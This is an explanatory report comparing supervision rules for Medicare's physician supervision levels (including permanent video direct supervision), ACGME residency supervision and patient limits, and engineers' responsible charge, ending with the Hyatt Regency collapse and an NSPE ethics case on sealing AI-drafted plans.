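An anesthesiologist who directs up to four cases must stay in the operating area. For most other work that staff do on a physician's behalf, Medicare requires one of three levels of supervision, which differ mainly in where the physician must be. It sets no list of tasks and no limit on cases. Medicare let physicians provide direct supervision, the middle level, by video as an emergency measure in 2020 and made this permanent for most services in January 2026, so one physician can cover several clinics at once.

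### The three levels

Medicare's regulation on diagnostic tests, which appears as eCFR's *§ 410.32 Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests*, defines the levels.

| Level | Where the physician must be | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General | Anywhere, but with overall direction and control of the work | An x-ray at a patient's home with portable equipment |
| Direct | In the office suite, or now usually on video, and immediately available to help throughout the service | A CT or MRI scan with contrast dye |
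| Personal | In the room during the procedure | An arthrogram, an x-ray of a joint after an injection of dye |

Under general supervision, the physician remains responsible for training the staff who perform the tests and for maintaining the equipment. The physician therefore oversees their work but may know nothing about a particular test until it is over. According to Radiology Today, the supervision levels apply only to performing the test. A physician must always interpret the results.

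The regulation doesn't define "immediately available" by time or distance. A billing specialist writing in ICD10monitor's *2026 Proposed Physician Fee Schedule* recalls that, despite years of trying to work it out, "we never really knew" whether "office suite" meant the same floor or close enough to arrive within 30 seconds or a minute.

### How a service gets its level

Medicare assigns a supervision level to each diagnostic test. Tests under the regulation need at least general supervision, and riskier tests need direct or personal supervision. Scans with contrast dye, which can cause a severe allergic reaction, are among the "Level 2" tests that require direct supervision, according to Reed Smith's *CMS Makes Virtual Direct Supervision of Level 2 Diagnostic Tests Permanent*.

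The level of supervision can also depend on who performs the test. A test that would normally require a physician in the room needs only direct supervision if a certified radiologist assistant performs it and state law allows this. Since direct supervision can now take place by video, the regulation appears to let a physician oversee some of these tests from another building.

The level of supervision required for treatment depends partly on where it takes place. Staff who treat patients in a physician's office generally need direct supervision, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows general supervision for behavioral health and for some services that coordinate a patient's care. In January 2020, Medicare lowered the requirement for treatment in hospital outpatient departments from direct to general supervision at all hospitals, although it can still assign a higher level to a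 particular service (Bradley, *CMS Lowers Physician Supervision Requirement for Outpatient Therapeutic Services*, 2019). A nurse may therefore need a physician close at hand to give an injection in an office but not in a hospital clinic. Hospitals usually have other physicians nearby, which may justify part of the difference.

CMS reasoned that general supervision was only a minimum and that hospitals could require more. The law firm Katten notes that a hospital's bylaws may require a physician in the room for complex services. But extra supervision costs the hospital money, so hospitals may treat the minimum as a target, as critics feared they would with minimum nurse ratios.

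### Billing staff's work under the physician's name

Medicare lets a practice bill for work by its staff as if the physician had done it, if the work is "incident to" the physician's own treatment of the patient. Physicians Practice (2025) explains that the physician must first see the patient and set the plan of care. Staff can then carry out that plan, usually under direct supervision. The supervising physician need not be the one treating the patient.

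Suppose Medicare pays a physician $100 for a follow-up visit. If a PA sees the patient under a physician's direct supervision, the practice can bill under the physician's name and receive $100. If no physician is available, the PA can still bill for the visit, but Medicare pays PAs and NPs 85% of the physician's rate, or $85. Nurses and medical assistants can't bill Medicare for such work themselves, so if one of them gives an allergy shot without the required supervision, the practice is entitled to nothing. Medicare also doesn't pay for a diagnostic test done without the required supervision, because it treats such a test as "not reasonable and necessary."

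The patient may get identical care in each case, so the practice has a financial reason to report that a physician was available. Medicare can't easily check this from the claim, which names the physician even when someone else did the work.

### From emergency measure to permanent rule

Direct supervision required a physician on the premises until the pandemic, when many physicians could not safely be there. An emergency rule, CMS's *Policy and Regulatory Revisions in Response to the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2020), let them supervise through live audio and video. The emergency ended in May 2023, but CMS repeatedly extended the change, eventually to the end of 2025.

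CMS was slow to make it permanent. ICD10monitor's *Telehealth Again in the Spotlight as Physician Fee Schedule Arrives* reports that in its 2025 rule the agency declined to do so for services in general while it considered patient safety. It made an exception for a narrow group of office services, which according to the National Law Review were brief visits that staff can handle without a physician and certain other services identified by their billing category.

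The 2026 rule went much further. CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* (2025) says that video can satisfy direct supervision for most incident-to services, diagnostic tests, and heart and lung rehabilitation. The Center for Connected Health Policy's *Final CY 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (2025) adds rural health clinics and federally funded community health centers. Separate rules cover diagnostic tests in hospital outpatient departments and the supervision of doctors in training.

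The connection must carry live audio and video, so a physician reachable only by telephone doesn't qualify. Personal supervision requires a physician in the room even when video is available.

The main exclusion covers operations with a "global surgery indicator" of 010 or 090, which shows how much follow-up care Medicare includes in the fee. Code 010 marks minor procedures with ten days of follow-up, and 090 marks major surgery with 90 days. According to the Center for Connected Health Policy, CMS excluded both so that the supervisor could still step in if complications arose. The exclusion probably matters most for minor procedures such as cutting out a skin growth, because few practices would leave major surgery to their staff. CMS also considered excluding procedures with code 000, whose fee includes no follow-up after the day of the procedure, but decided to allow video supervision for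 them.

The number of follow-up days is an imperfect guide to how quickly a patient might need a physician. Contrast dye and allergy shots can cause a life-threatening reaction within minutes, but the exclusion doesn't apply to them because neither involves surgery. *Virtual direct supervision permanent for Medicare*, from the allergists' society ACAAI, lists allergy shots among the services physicians may now supervise by video.

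Bass, Berry & Sims' *CMS Finalizes Virtual Direct Supervision Extension and Rule Changes* argues that a physician supervising remotely doesn't have to observe the service, because a supervisor in the office never had to be in the same room. The regulation supports this reading, because it requires the physician to be virtually present and immediately available, and says that direct supervision doesn't mean being in the room. If this reading is right, a physician can supervise a morning of scans without opening a video call, as long as staff could start one at any moment.

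### Access, safety and overuse

CMS described its decision as balancing patient safety, quality and the risk of improper billing against access to care and the limited supply of clinicians, according to Bass, Berry & Sims. Morgan Lewis' *Virtual Direct Supervision Allowed for Incident to Medicare Billing* (2026) says positive feedback about access and staffing had led the agency to extend the emergency policy.

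Video supervision can improve access to care. Under the old rule, a rural clinic whose only physician was away on Tuesdays could not offer contrast scans or allergy shots that day unless another qualified supervisor came in. With video it can, and patients don't have to travel or wait. Mondaq's *CMS Finalizes Virtual Direct Supervision Extension and Rule Changes* reports that many commenters on the 2025 extension supported it, and most asked CMS to make the policy permanent. The American Medical Association had long campaigned for the change and welcomed it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS finalizes increased pay rates for physicians in 2026*. Physicians know better than most people what supervision requires, but they also gain income from a rule that lets them supervise from elsewhere.

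The main safety objection is that a physician on a screen can give instructions but can't treat the patient. If a patient stops breathing after an injection of dye, someone in the clinic has to give the adrenaline and open the airway. A well-trained nurse may do this as well as a physician, and a video call may help, but a technologist working alone may not be able to do it at all. The risk depends heavily on who is in the clinic. The definition of direct supervision doesn't specify who that must be, and it leaves staff training to the physician, who is now allowed to be absent.

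Video supervision could also raise Medicare's costs without improving care. A practice whose PAs used to bill $85 for a visit can now bill $100 for the same visit if a physician is available online and the visit meets the other incident-to conditions. The practice can also offer more tests and injections at sites where no physician works. Some of these would meet a real need, but others would be profitable services that patients don't need.

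CMS has considered a different kind of limit for remote monitoring, in which staff track readings such as blood pressure from patients' homes. For 2027 it proposed to pay for this work only when a practice's own employees do it, according to the AMA's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026). In November the agency backed off an immediate restriction on outside vendors, Landi (2026) reports in *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts for 2027*. Such a restriction would make it harder for a physician to take on hundreds of patients through a contractor, but it wouldn't limit how many employees a physician supervises.

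CMS's summary of the 2026 rule gives no figures on patient outcomes or billing under the emergency policy, although that policy had been in force for more than five years. A useful study would compare how patients fared after severe reactions to contrast dye at sites with a physician in the building and at sites where the physician supervised by video. Severe reactions are rare, so the study would need records from many sites, showing who was present and how long the physician took to respond.

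### One physician and six clinics

Section 410.32 regulates how available the supervisor must be, but sets no general limit on how many people or sites one physician may supervise. The lack of a limit mattered less when direct supervision required physical presence, because a physician could be in only one office suite at a time. Video removes that physical limit, and the 2026 rule didn't add a numerical one. Medicare does set a limit for independent diagnostic testing facilities, which are separate from hospitals and physicians' offices. A physician may provide general supervision at no more than three of these sites.

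Suppose a practice has six clinics, each with one PA and four nurses or medical assistants. Under the old rule, having physicians directly supervise all six clinics required one physician in each building. Now one physician can supervise all 30 people from home.

Whether that physician is really available depends on how often the clinics need help. Suppose each clinic needs the physician for three minutes in every hour, at times unrelated to the other clinics' needs. When one clinic calls, the chance that none of the other five needs the physician is 0.95^5, or 77%, so the chance that the physician is already needed elsewhere is 23%. The table shows how this changes with the number of clinics and the amount of help each needs.

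| Clinics | Physician already needed elsewhere, at 3 minutes per clinic per hour | At 6 minutes per clinic per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 19% |
| 6 | 23% | 41% |
| 12 | 43% | 69% |

If six clinics each need three minutes of help an hour, the physician is busy for only 18 minutes of that hour, but almost one call in four comes while another clinic needs help. Most calls can wait, and the physician can interrupt a routine question to deal with an emergency. But a physician who can't break away from one patient isn't immediately available to another, so the rule implies some limit on the number of clinics. That limit is hard to enforce because the definition doesn't require the practice to record unanswered calls.

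Physicians can reduce the problem by sharing clinics, as anesthesiologists do by helping in each other's rooms. If two physicians cover twelve clinics together, about 10% of calls come when both are already needed elsewhere, compared with 23% when each covers six clinics alone. The regulation allows this but doesn't require it.

The practice's income doesn't depend on how often the clinics call. If each PA has 20 follow-up visits a day that qualify for incident-to billing, the extra $15 per visit brings in $300 a day per clinic, or $1,800 for all six. Over 250 working days that comes to $450,000, which could pay for much or all of the physician's time.

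State law may still prohibit this arrangement. California's cap of eight PAs at any one time would allow it, but Kansas lets a physician supervise at most five PAs at separate locations, even with the medical board's approval. Neither cap applies to the 24 nurses and medical assistants.

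## Medical residents: supervision and patient limits that change with experience

A resident is a doctor who has finished medical school and is training in a specialty, usually for at least three years. Residents treat patients from the start, but a fully trained doctor, the attending physician, is ultimately responsible for each patient's care. Unlike most caps on PAs and pharmacy technicians, the rules for residents depend on experience. First-year residents have the closest supervision and the lowest patient limits, and as they learn, supervision loosens and the limits rise.

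The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), a private organization that accredits training programs in the United States, sets these rules. A program that breaks them can receive a citation and, in serious cases, lose its accreditation.

### From direct supervision to oversight

In its *Common Program Requirements*, which apply to every specialty, the ACGME (2026) defines three levels of supervision.

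| Level | What the supervising physician does |
|---|---|
| Direct | Is with the resident for the key parts of the patient's care, or follows it live from elsewhere if the specialty allows this |
| Indirect | Isn't watching, but is immediately available for guidance and can step in to supervise directly |
| Oversight | Reviews the care afterward and gives feedback |

The names differ from Medicare's, whose "direct" supervision doesn't require the physician to watch and so is closer to the ACGME's indirect level.

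First-year residents must start under direct supervision. The ACGME (2026) rules for internal medicine let them move to indirect supervision once they have shown the necessary skills, but a supervising physician must still be able to join them immediately when they work in the hospital.

The attending must decide how much to delegate based on both the patient's needs and the resident's skills. A resident might treat a routine pneumonia with only a review afterward, then an hour later need a supervisor in the room for a first attempt at draining fluid from a patient's chest.

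Each program must write its own guidelines for when residents call the attending, because the ACGME has no national list of events that always require a call. Programs must also define when a supervisor has to be physically present. A program might require a call before a patient moves to intensive care, for example. The University of Minnesota's *Supervision Policy* includes a "When to Call the Attending" card for a surgical intensive care rotation. With a specific list, unlike a general duty to ask for help, a resident who doesn't realize that a patient is in danger can still recognize an event that requires a call. But because each program writes its own list, the same event may require a call at one hospital and not at another.

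### Who decides that a resident is ready

Evidence from anesthesia supports tying supervision to experience. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* examined surgical cases at a single hospital and found that the anesthesia provider's experience was the only significant independent predictor of medication errors. Errors were reported in about 0.1% of cases, but were markedly more likely when a resident or intern worked under an attending than when an attending handled the case. The study may overstate this difference because it relied on reported errors, and a case with two doctors has more people to report one.

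The program director and faculty decide when a resident moves up a level. The common rules don't set a required number of months or cases. A committee of at least three faculty members advises the director and faculty, and reviews every resident's evaluations at least twice a year. The evaluations come from sources such as faculty, other residents, patients and the residents themselves. The committee compares them with the Milestones, which describe what a resident can do at successive stages of training in each area of competence.

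Many programs also use entrustable professional activities, which the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate proposed in 2005. Each activity is a piece of work, such as admitting a patient with a common illness, whereas a Milestone describes a person's skill. Supervisors decide how much supervision the resident needs for each activity. That decision is more useful than a Milestone to an attending on a night shift, who needs to know whether the resident can admit a particular patient alone.

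Either method depends on honest ratings, and faculty have reasons to be lenient. They work beside the residents they rate, and a poor rating can lead to a remediation plan and a formal process. Holding a resident back also gives more work to the attendings who must supervise directly. Medical educators call the reluctance to give a deserved poor rating "failure to fail". The program director, who has the final word on promotion, is also supposed to be the residents' advocate and adviser. The ACGME (2026), in guidance accompanying a proposed revision of its rules, tells programs to consider how the director's presence might affect the rest of the committee.

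Honest raters can also disagree. In a trial of residents' work schedules, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), two trained physicians independently classified each suspected error using written definitions. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, was 0.52 to 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers call this good, but a competency committee has the harder task of judging a person from months of such events. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* reports that attendings also differ considerably in how much autonomy they give residents in emergency departments, so a resident's independence may depend partly on who is on duty.

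### Patient limits in internal medicine

The internal medicine rules limit both how many new patients a resident takes on and how many the resident looks after at once.

| | First-year resident | Senior resident supervising one first-year | Senior resident supervising two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients per admitting day | 5, plus 2 transfers | No separate limit | 10, plus 4 transfers |
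| New patients in 48 hours | 8 | No separate limit | 16 |
| Patients under ongoing care | 10 | 14 | 20 |

Limits on patients per nurse ignore the work of admissions and discharges. Limits for residents address this by also counting new patients. A first-year resident who discharges six of ten patients in the morning has room for six more under the limit on ongoing patients, but can admit only five, unless some are transfers.

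The limits for senior residents are on the number of patients, unlike caps on PAs, which are on the number of people supervised. Each number in the last column is twice the first-year limit, so a senior resident with two first-years can let both work at their maximum. With three first-years, the team is still limited to 20 patients, an average of fewer than seven per first-year.

The patient limits don't depend on how sick the patients are, so ten who are almost ready to go home count the same as ten who might die overnight. The common rules partly make up for this by requiring programs to consider the severity of illness, the resident's ability and the available support when they assign work. The limits are therefore maximums, and a program that stays within them can still break the rules.

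In outpatient clinics, a faculty member may supervise at most four residents or other learners at a time, and may not treat other patients while supervising more than two. The ACGME classifies this as a "detail" requirement, so programs that substantially meet its standards for outcomes can use another approach. The patient limits are "core" requirements, which have no such exception. On hospital wards, the rules set no maximum number of residents per attending.

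The main patient limits have lasted at least a decade. The ACGME (2013) allowed five new patients a day plus two transfers, and the ACGME (2016) had today's limits of eight new patients in 48 hours and ten under ongoing care. From 2011 to 2017, the ACGME also limited first-year residents to 16 hours of work in a row, but it dropped that limit. Now all residents can work 24 hours in a row, plus up to four more for handing over patients and for education, as long as they average no more than 80 hours a week.

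### Shorter shifts and heavier patient loads

The 16-hour limit was meant to reduce mistakes by tired doctors, but Landrigan and colleagues point out that it came without money for more staff or firm limits on workload. The ACGME dropped it after a trial in surgery programs found that limits on first-year residents' shifts had not changed the rate of deaths or serious complications. A later trial in internal medicine also found no change in deaths, although Landrigan and colleagues doubt that it was large enough to detect one.

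A trial tested shorter shifts in six pediatric intensive care units between 2013 and 2017. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of at most 16 hours, in random order. Units had four months to adjust to each schedule before the eight months began. All the residents were in their second year or later. Physicians followed them around the clock, for a total of 72,102 hours, and nurses searched patients' charts for errors. The reviewers who classified the errors didn't know which schedule was in use.

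| | Shifts of 24 hours or more | Shifts of 16 hours or less |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' work per week | 68.4 hours | 61.9 hours |
| Residents' sleep per week | 49.1 hours | 52.9 hours |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Serious errors by residents per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Serious errors by all staff per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

Residents on the shorter shifts slept more but made more serious errors. After adjustment for the hospital and the period, their rate of serious errors was 53% higher (confidence interval 37% to 72%), the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

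The heavier patient load is the most likely reason errors rose on the shorter shifts, when each resident had 31% more patients. Shorter hours alone would raise the load by about 10%, because fewer residents are present at any moment, and the units also had 7% more patient-days. The rest presumably came from how each hospital rearranged its staff. Before the change, one unit had four or five patients per resident and another had ten, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*. Errors rose at the three units with the heaviest starting loads and fell at the one with the lightest. An earlier trial at a single hospital kept workload constant, and residents there made 36% more serious errors on the schedule with long shifts.

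Still, the trial doesn't prove that workload was the cause. The researchers didn't randomize the number of patients per resident, and adjusting for it gave contradictory results. In one version of the model, shorter shifts reduced errors by 46%. When they grouped residents into thirds by workload instead, shorter shifts increased errors by 32%. Errors by staff other than residents also rose, from about 53 to 84 per 1,000 patient-days. Overloaded residents may have left more work to others, but more frequent handovers could also have caused mistakes throughout the unit.

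The result is a strong warning against limiting only one part of a job. If residents work fewer hours and the hospital hires nobody, someone has to care for the same patients in less time. A patient limit would protect the residents, but the remaining patients would still need a doctor. Under MUSC's *Admissions and Patient Load* (2024), the policy of an internal medicine program in South Carolina, the senior resident notifies the chief resident when a first-year resident reaches five admissions or is overwhelmed sooner. They then decide what to do with further patients. The ACGME's limits don't apply to attendings, so work can move to them without breaking any of these rules.

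### What closer supervision does to learning

A rule could instead require attendings to spend more time with residents. Ciarkowski's *Increasing inpatient attending supervision does not decrease medical errors* summarizes a 2018 trial of this by Finn and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital. It covered 22 attendings, 44 two-week teaching blocks and 1,259 hospital stays. Each attending provided both standard and closer supervision, in random order. Under closer supervision, the attending joined the residents' daily rounds on patients already admitted, while under standard supervision the attending was available but didn't join those rounds.

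There were 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision and 107.6 without it. The 15% difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.21). If closer supervision had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. Any benefit was too small or too variable for the trial to detect, but this doesn't show that closer supervision is useless.

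The effect on residents was clearer. First-year residents spoke for an average of 55 minutes when the attending joined rounds and 64 minutes when the attending didn't. With the attending present, 72% of them felt autonomous, compared with 91% without. Among the senior residents who led the teams, the figures were 58% and 97%. All the attendings rated the quality of care highly when they joined rounds, compared with 80% when they didn't, so they may have overestimated how much their presence helped.

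These are signs that residents got less practice, but nobody followed them into independent work to see whether those with more autonomy became better doctors. Ciarkowski also cautions that this was one hospital whose program emphasizes autonomy, so residents elsewhere might react differently. Piquette, Mylopoulos and LeBlanc (2012) noted in *Effects of levels of clinical supervision during simulated ICU scenarios* that little research had been done on how closer supervision affects learning.

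The possible harm is large because a career is much longer than a residency. Suppose closer supervision prevents ten errors a year for three years, but the doctor then makes two more errors a year over a thirty-year career because of the lost practice. The supervision would have prevented 30 errors and caused 60. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a study that ends with the residency would count only the errors prevented.

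*A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* compared ordinary teams at a Los Angeles public hospital, with five trainees per attending, to smaller teams with two or three. Residents and attendings on the smaller teams reported better education, more teaching and more time for patients. Deaths, readmissions and lengths of stay did not differ, but the smaller teams treated only 184 patients, too few to detect anything but a very large difference in deaths. Extra attending time seems to help residents learn when attendings spend it teaching, but may hinder learning when attendings take over decisions that residents could have made.

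### Replacing the training year with assessed ability

The revision that the ACGME proposed in September 2026 would take effect in July 2028. The comment period ended on October 23. The revision would remove the training year from the factors that determine a resident's workload and rely on assessments of ability instead. Specialties could still set patient limits, so those for internal medicine might survive. The draft also appears to drop the general rule that first-year residents start under direct supervision. Each program would instead have to follow a written policy that defines when direct supervision is necessary, when residents must contact their supervisor, and how the program decides a resident is ready for more independence.

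Basing limits on assessed ability instead of training year would let a strong first-year resident advance sooner and keep a weak third-year under closer watch. But an outsider can't check an assessment as easily as a training year, and a lenient committee can inflate the assessment.

Programs could make these assessments more objective by requiring a set number of successful supervised procedures, an example in the ACGME's guidance. The number would have to be high to screen out weaker residents reliably. If a program required ten successes in a row, a resident who fails one procedure in ten would have a 35% chance of passing in the first ten attempts. Requiring thirty in a row would cut the chance of passing in the first thirty attempts to 4%, but a much better resident, who fails only one in fifty, would then have just a 55% chance. Residents might also not get thirty attempts at an uncommon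 procedure before their training ends.

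## Engineering responsible charge: supervision without a number

The rules for engineers in the United States rely only on a judgment about whether the engineer was in responsible charge of the work, while the rules for residents combine patient limits with judgments about each resident's ability.

### What the engineer must control

The definition of responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision comes from a model law for states to follow, according to *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, publishes the model law.

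States add their own detail. *Section 6703* of the California Business and Professions Code requires the engineer to exercise "independent control and direction" of the design, using their own initiative, skill and judgment. *Chapter 330-X-2* of the Alabama Administrative Code adds legal responsibility for the work. The 2004 text of *61G15-18.011 Definitions* in the Florida Administrative Code focuses on decisions that could endanger the public, such as the choice of materials, design methods and tests. The engineer must make or approve each of these decisions before anyone acts on it. On a parking garage, a drafter could decide how to arrange the drawings but could not switch to a weaker grade of steel without the engineer's approval.

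Florida also separates responsible charge from management. A department head who hires engineers and approves budgets is not in responsible charge of a bridge without also exercising engineering judgment on it.

An engineer's seal is a stamp or electronic mark that identifies the engineer. Under Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005), engineers seal final documents that they prepared or that others prepared under their "immediate personal supervision", and they are personally responsible for the contents. The seal therefore shows which engineer controlled the work and will answer for it. Florida defines a sealed certification as an engineer's statement that, to the best of their knowledge, they performed the services in line with accepted practice, and not as a guarantee.

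### How a board tests for control

Florida's main test is whether the engineer can answer questions about the design. For the parking garage, a board might ask why the engineer chose concrete over steel, which building code applied and how the engineer calculated the loads. The answers have to show that the engineer made each choice and knew enough to make it, but not that it was the best one. The engineer should also be able to define the "span and degree of control" and explain how they exercised it.

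Other parts of the test cover the work done before the design was finished. The engineer must have been able to review the work at any time and must know the technical abilities of the people doing it. NCDOT (2026), North Carolina's transportation department, tells its engineers that the state requires authority to change, reject or approve work in progress as well as the final product. NSPE wants the engineer involved "from conception to completion" and doesn't accept a review of finished drawings as responsible charge.

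The timing matters because finished drawings can hide a bad early decision. If a junior engineer assumes the soil under the garage is firmer than it is, every later calculation may follow correctly from that assumption, and someone who checks only the final calculations could find no mistake. An engineer who was there when the team chose the foundation would have had a reason to ask about the soil tests.

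### Why there is no ratio

The state rules don't explain why they set no limit on the number of subordinates, but that number would be a poor measure of what the rules require. Suppose each important decision takes an engineer an hour. One engineer oversees 20 drafters on a single bridge, which raises ten such decisions a week. Another oversees two drafters who work on 30 small buildings, each of which raises two a week. The first engineer needs ten hours a week for these decisions and the second needs 60. A cap of ten people per engineer would forbid the first arrangement and allow the second.

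Responsible charge indirectly limits how much work an engineer can supervise, because the engineer may have to explain the decisions in every project they seal. *N.J. Admin. Code § 13:40-9.1* requires engineers to keep records showing that they personally directed their subordinates and controlled the quality of their work. An engineer who can't show this for one project can lose the license needed for all the others. Florida and California specify that responsible charge doesn't refer to financial liability, so an employer or insurer may pay for the damage, but neither can lose the license in the engineer's place.

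This deterrent depends on the chance of getting caught. Engineers collect the fee for a sealed project soon and may never face discipline, so some seal plans they have hardly looked at, a practice known as plan stamping.

### Remote teams and other engineers' designs

Engineers can supervise from a distance more easily than physicians can. Florida lets an engineer who isn't on site make decisions by email, video or fax, and requires only that the engineer be available within a reasonable time. Medicare's direct supervision rule requires a physician to be available immediately. The difference makes sense because a patient who stops breathing needs help at once, while a drafter can usually wait a few hours for an answer.

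North Carolina has also dropped its requirement that engineers employ the people they supervise. NC Construction News' *Law* explains that under the old rule, engineers were expected to handle client contacts, financial control and employee training as well as the design. The new rule requires full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, according to the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024). This is closer to the rule's purpose, since an engineer can control a contractor's design without managing the contractor's payroll.

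Raybon's *From the Executive Director* (2025), a column by the head of the state's engineering board, explains that Florida firms may likewise send drafting and analysis overseas if a Florida engineer reviews, oversees and seals the result. When work goes overseas, the hardest part of Florida's test to meet is probably personal knowledge of the staff's abilities. An engineer may know three colleagues' weaknesses well after a year in the same office, but know almost nothing about a dozen drafters whom a contractor assigns and replaces.

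An engineer who takes over another's design was not involved from the start, so Florida has a separate rule for reusing sealed plans. An earlier version, Florida Administrative Code's *61G15-27.001 Procedures for a Successor Professional Engineer*, required the second engineer to show that they had "in fact recreated" all of the first engineer's work. Under Florida Administrative Code's *Rule 61G15-27.001* (2019), the second engineer must still be able to produce records of calculations, site visits and research on demand, but doesn't have to redraw the plans. Taking over a design properly can therefore require almost as much work as starting again, apart from the drafting.

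Boards have pursued such cases even when the design was sound. In *Bruce F. Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects*, the original designer refused to seal the plans unless paid another $17,000, so the client hired Bird, an engineer. Bird reviewed the plans, changed them to satisfy the planning commission and sealed every page. Nobody claimed the final plans were substandard, but in 2003 the board sought to discipline Bird, and he contested its reading of the law in court.

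### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. G.C.E. International had done the structural engineering. Its president, Jack Gillum, had put his seal on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, who worked under him, was the project engineer. The account below comes from the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

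In the original design, steel rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one. Each walkway hung directly from the rods, so the connections at each level held up only one walkway. The steel fabricator, Havens, found this hard to make and proposed two sets of rods. One set would hold the fourth-floor walkway, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the one above it. The change doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections.

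Federal investigators found that the connections in the original design had 60% of the strength the building code required, and that the change reduced this to 31%. The change would have reduced even a connection that met the code to about half the required strength, so one calculation at this stage could have exposed the danger. Duncan approved the change without doing the necessary calculations and told the architect it was safe.

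He and Gillum had several chances to find the problem.

| Stage | Review that was needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Structural drawings | Duncan designs the connections or tells Havens to do it | Duncan expected Havens to design them, but the drawings looked complete, so Havens didn't |
| Sealing | Gillum checks the drawing or makes sure that someone has | He sealed it without doing either |
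| Change to two sets of rods | Duncan calculates the new loads | He approved it without the necessary calculations |
| Havens's shop drawings, which show how to make each part | The firm checks each special connection in detail | A technician asked about the change, and Duncan replied that it was basically the same |
| Recheck after part of the atrium roof fell during construction | The firm checks all the atrium's steel, for an extra fee | It checked only the roof steel, but reported that the walkways were satisfactory |

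Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found Duncan and Gillum guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as conscious indifference to a professional duty. The board revoked both engineers' licenses and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld the revocations in 1988. It reversed only a finding of misconduct over Gillum's part in the recheck, because the board's complaint had not included that charge.

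Gillum argued that he could not be responsible for drawings by another company's employees, over whom he had no authority. Both engineers also said that structural engineers customarily leave some connections to the fabricator. The court replied that custom could not override the statute. An engineer could let a fabricator design a connection but had a "non-delegable" duty to make sure it was strong enough. Gillum had sealed the plans without disclaiming any part of the project, so under the law at the time he was responsible for all of its structural engineering, including drawings Havens made afterward. The firm and Gillum were also responsible for Duncan's failures.

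### Checking control before something fails

A cap on subordinates would probably not have prevented the collapse. The court's account doesn't suggest that Gillum was supervising too many engineers, and the critical failures involved only one of them, Duncan. Responsible charge fits the case much better, because it applied to both Duncan, who failed to do the calculations, and Gillum, who sealed the drawings without making sure anyone had done them.

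But the board acted only after 114 people had died. The court held that the engineers were subject to discipline whether or not anything collapsed, so the board could legally have acted sooner, though someone would have had to notice the problem first. Anyone could see Gillum's seal on the plans, but only an engineer who went through the calculations could have discovered that some were missing. A third walkway of similar design was still hanging after the collapse, and it also had a high probability of failing during the building's life.

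Current enforcement also relies heavily on complaints. In the year to June 2025, Florida's board processed 192 complaints about engineering practice and found 96 legally sufficient, according to figures published with Raybon's column. It issued 17 final orders, suspended two licenses and revoked none, in a year when 41,603 engineers renewed their licenses. Those figures cover every kind of violation. They could mean that nearly all engineers control the work they seal, or that boards rarely hear about those who don't.

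Boards could ask the same questions before anything goes wrong by picking sealed projects at random. Suppose an engineer seals 200 projects a year and has no real control over 50 of them. A complaint about one random project has a 25% chance of involving one of those 50. If a board picks five projects, it has about a 77% chance of including at least one of them. Each interview would need an expert who understands the design, so this would cost far more than counting subordinates. It would also miss engineers who lacked control but studied the file beforehand. Dated records of decisions and corrections, like those New Jersey's rule calls for, are harder to invent later.

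### Sealing work produced with AI

In 1990, NSPE's ethics board decided that an engineer could seal drawings that the engineer, or someone under the engineer's direction, had made with design software. The board returned to the question in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*.

The case concerns an environmental engineer whose mentor used to check the engineer's reports but has retired. The engineer uses AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to produce plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The engineer checks the report thoroughly against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that dimensions in the plans don't line up and that the plans lack safety features required by local regulations.

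The ethics board found that the engineer had kept control of the report but not of the plans. It held that sealing the plans was unethical because the engineer had not maintained responsible charge, and that technical work by AI needs at least as much scrutiny as work by people. The engineer had also entered the client's confidential information into the software without permission and left citations out of the report. The engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though the board encouraged disclosure when AI plays a substantial role.

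The decision on the report is hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition of responsible charge. The AI wrote the first draft and the engineer checked it afterward, which looks like the kind of review NSPE considers insufficient. The decision may still fit the definition because the engineer had monitored the site for over a year and chosen the information to give the software, and so was involved well before the draft existed. The opinion compares the draft to one by an intern, but it doesn't specify how much an engineer must do before the software starts.

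The poor review was also easy to prove because the client found errors. If the AI had produced flawless plans, the engineer would have had just as little control over them, but the client would have had no reason to complain. Better software could therefore make structures safer while making it harder to tell which engineers are reviewing the work.

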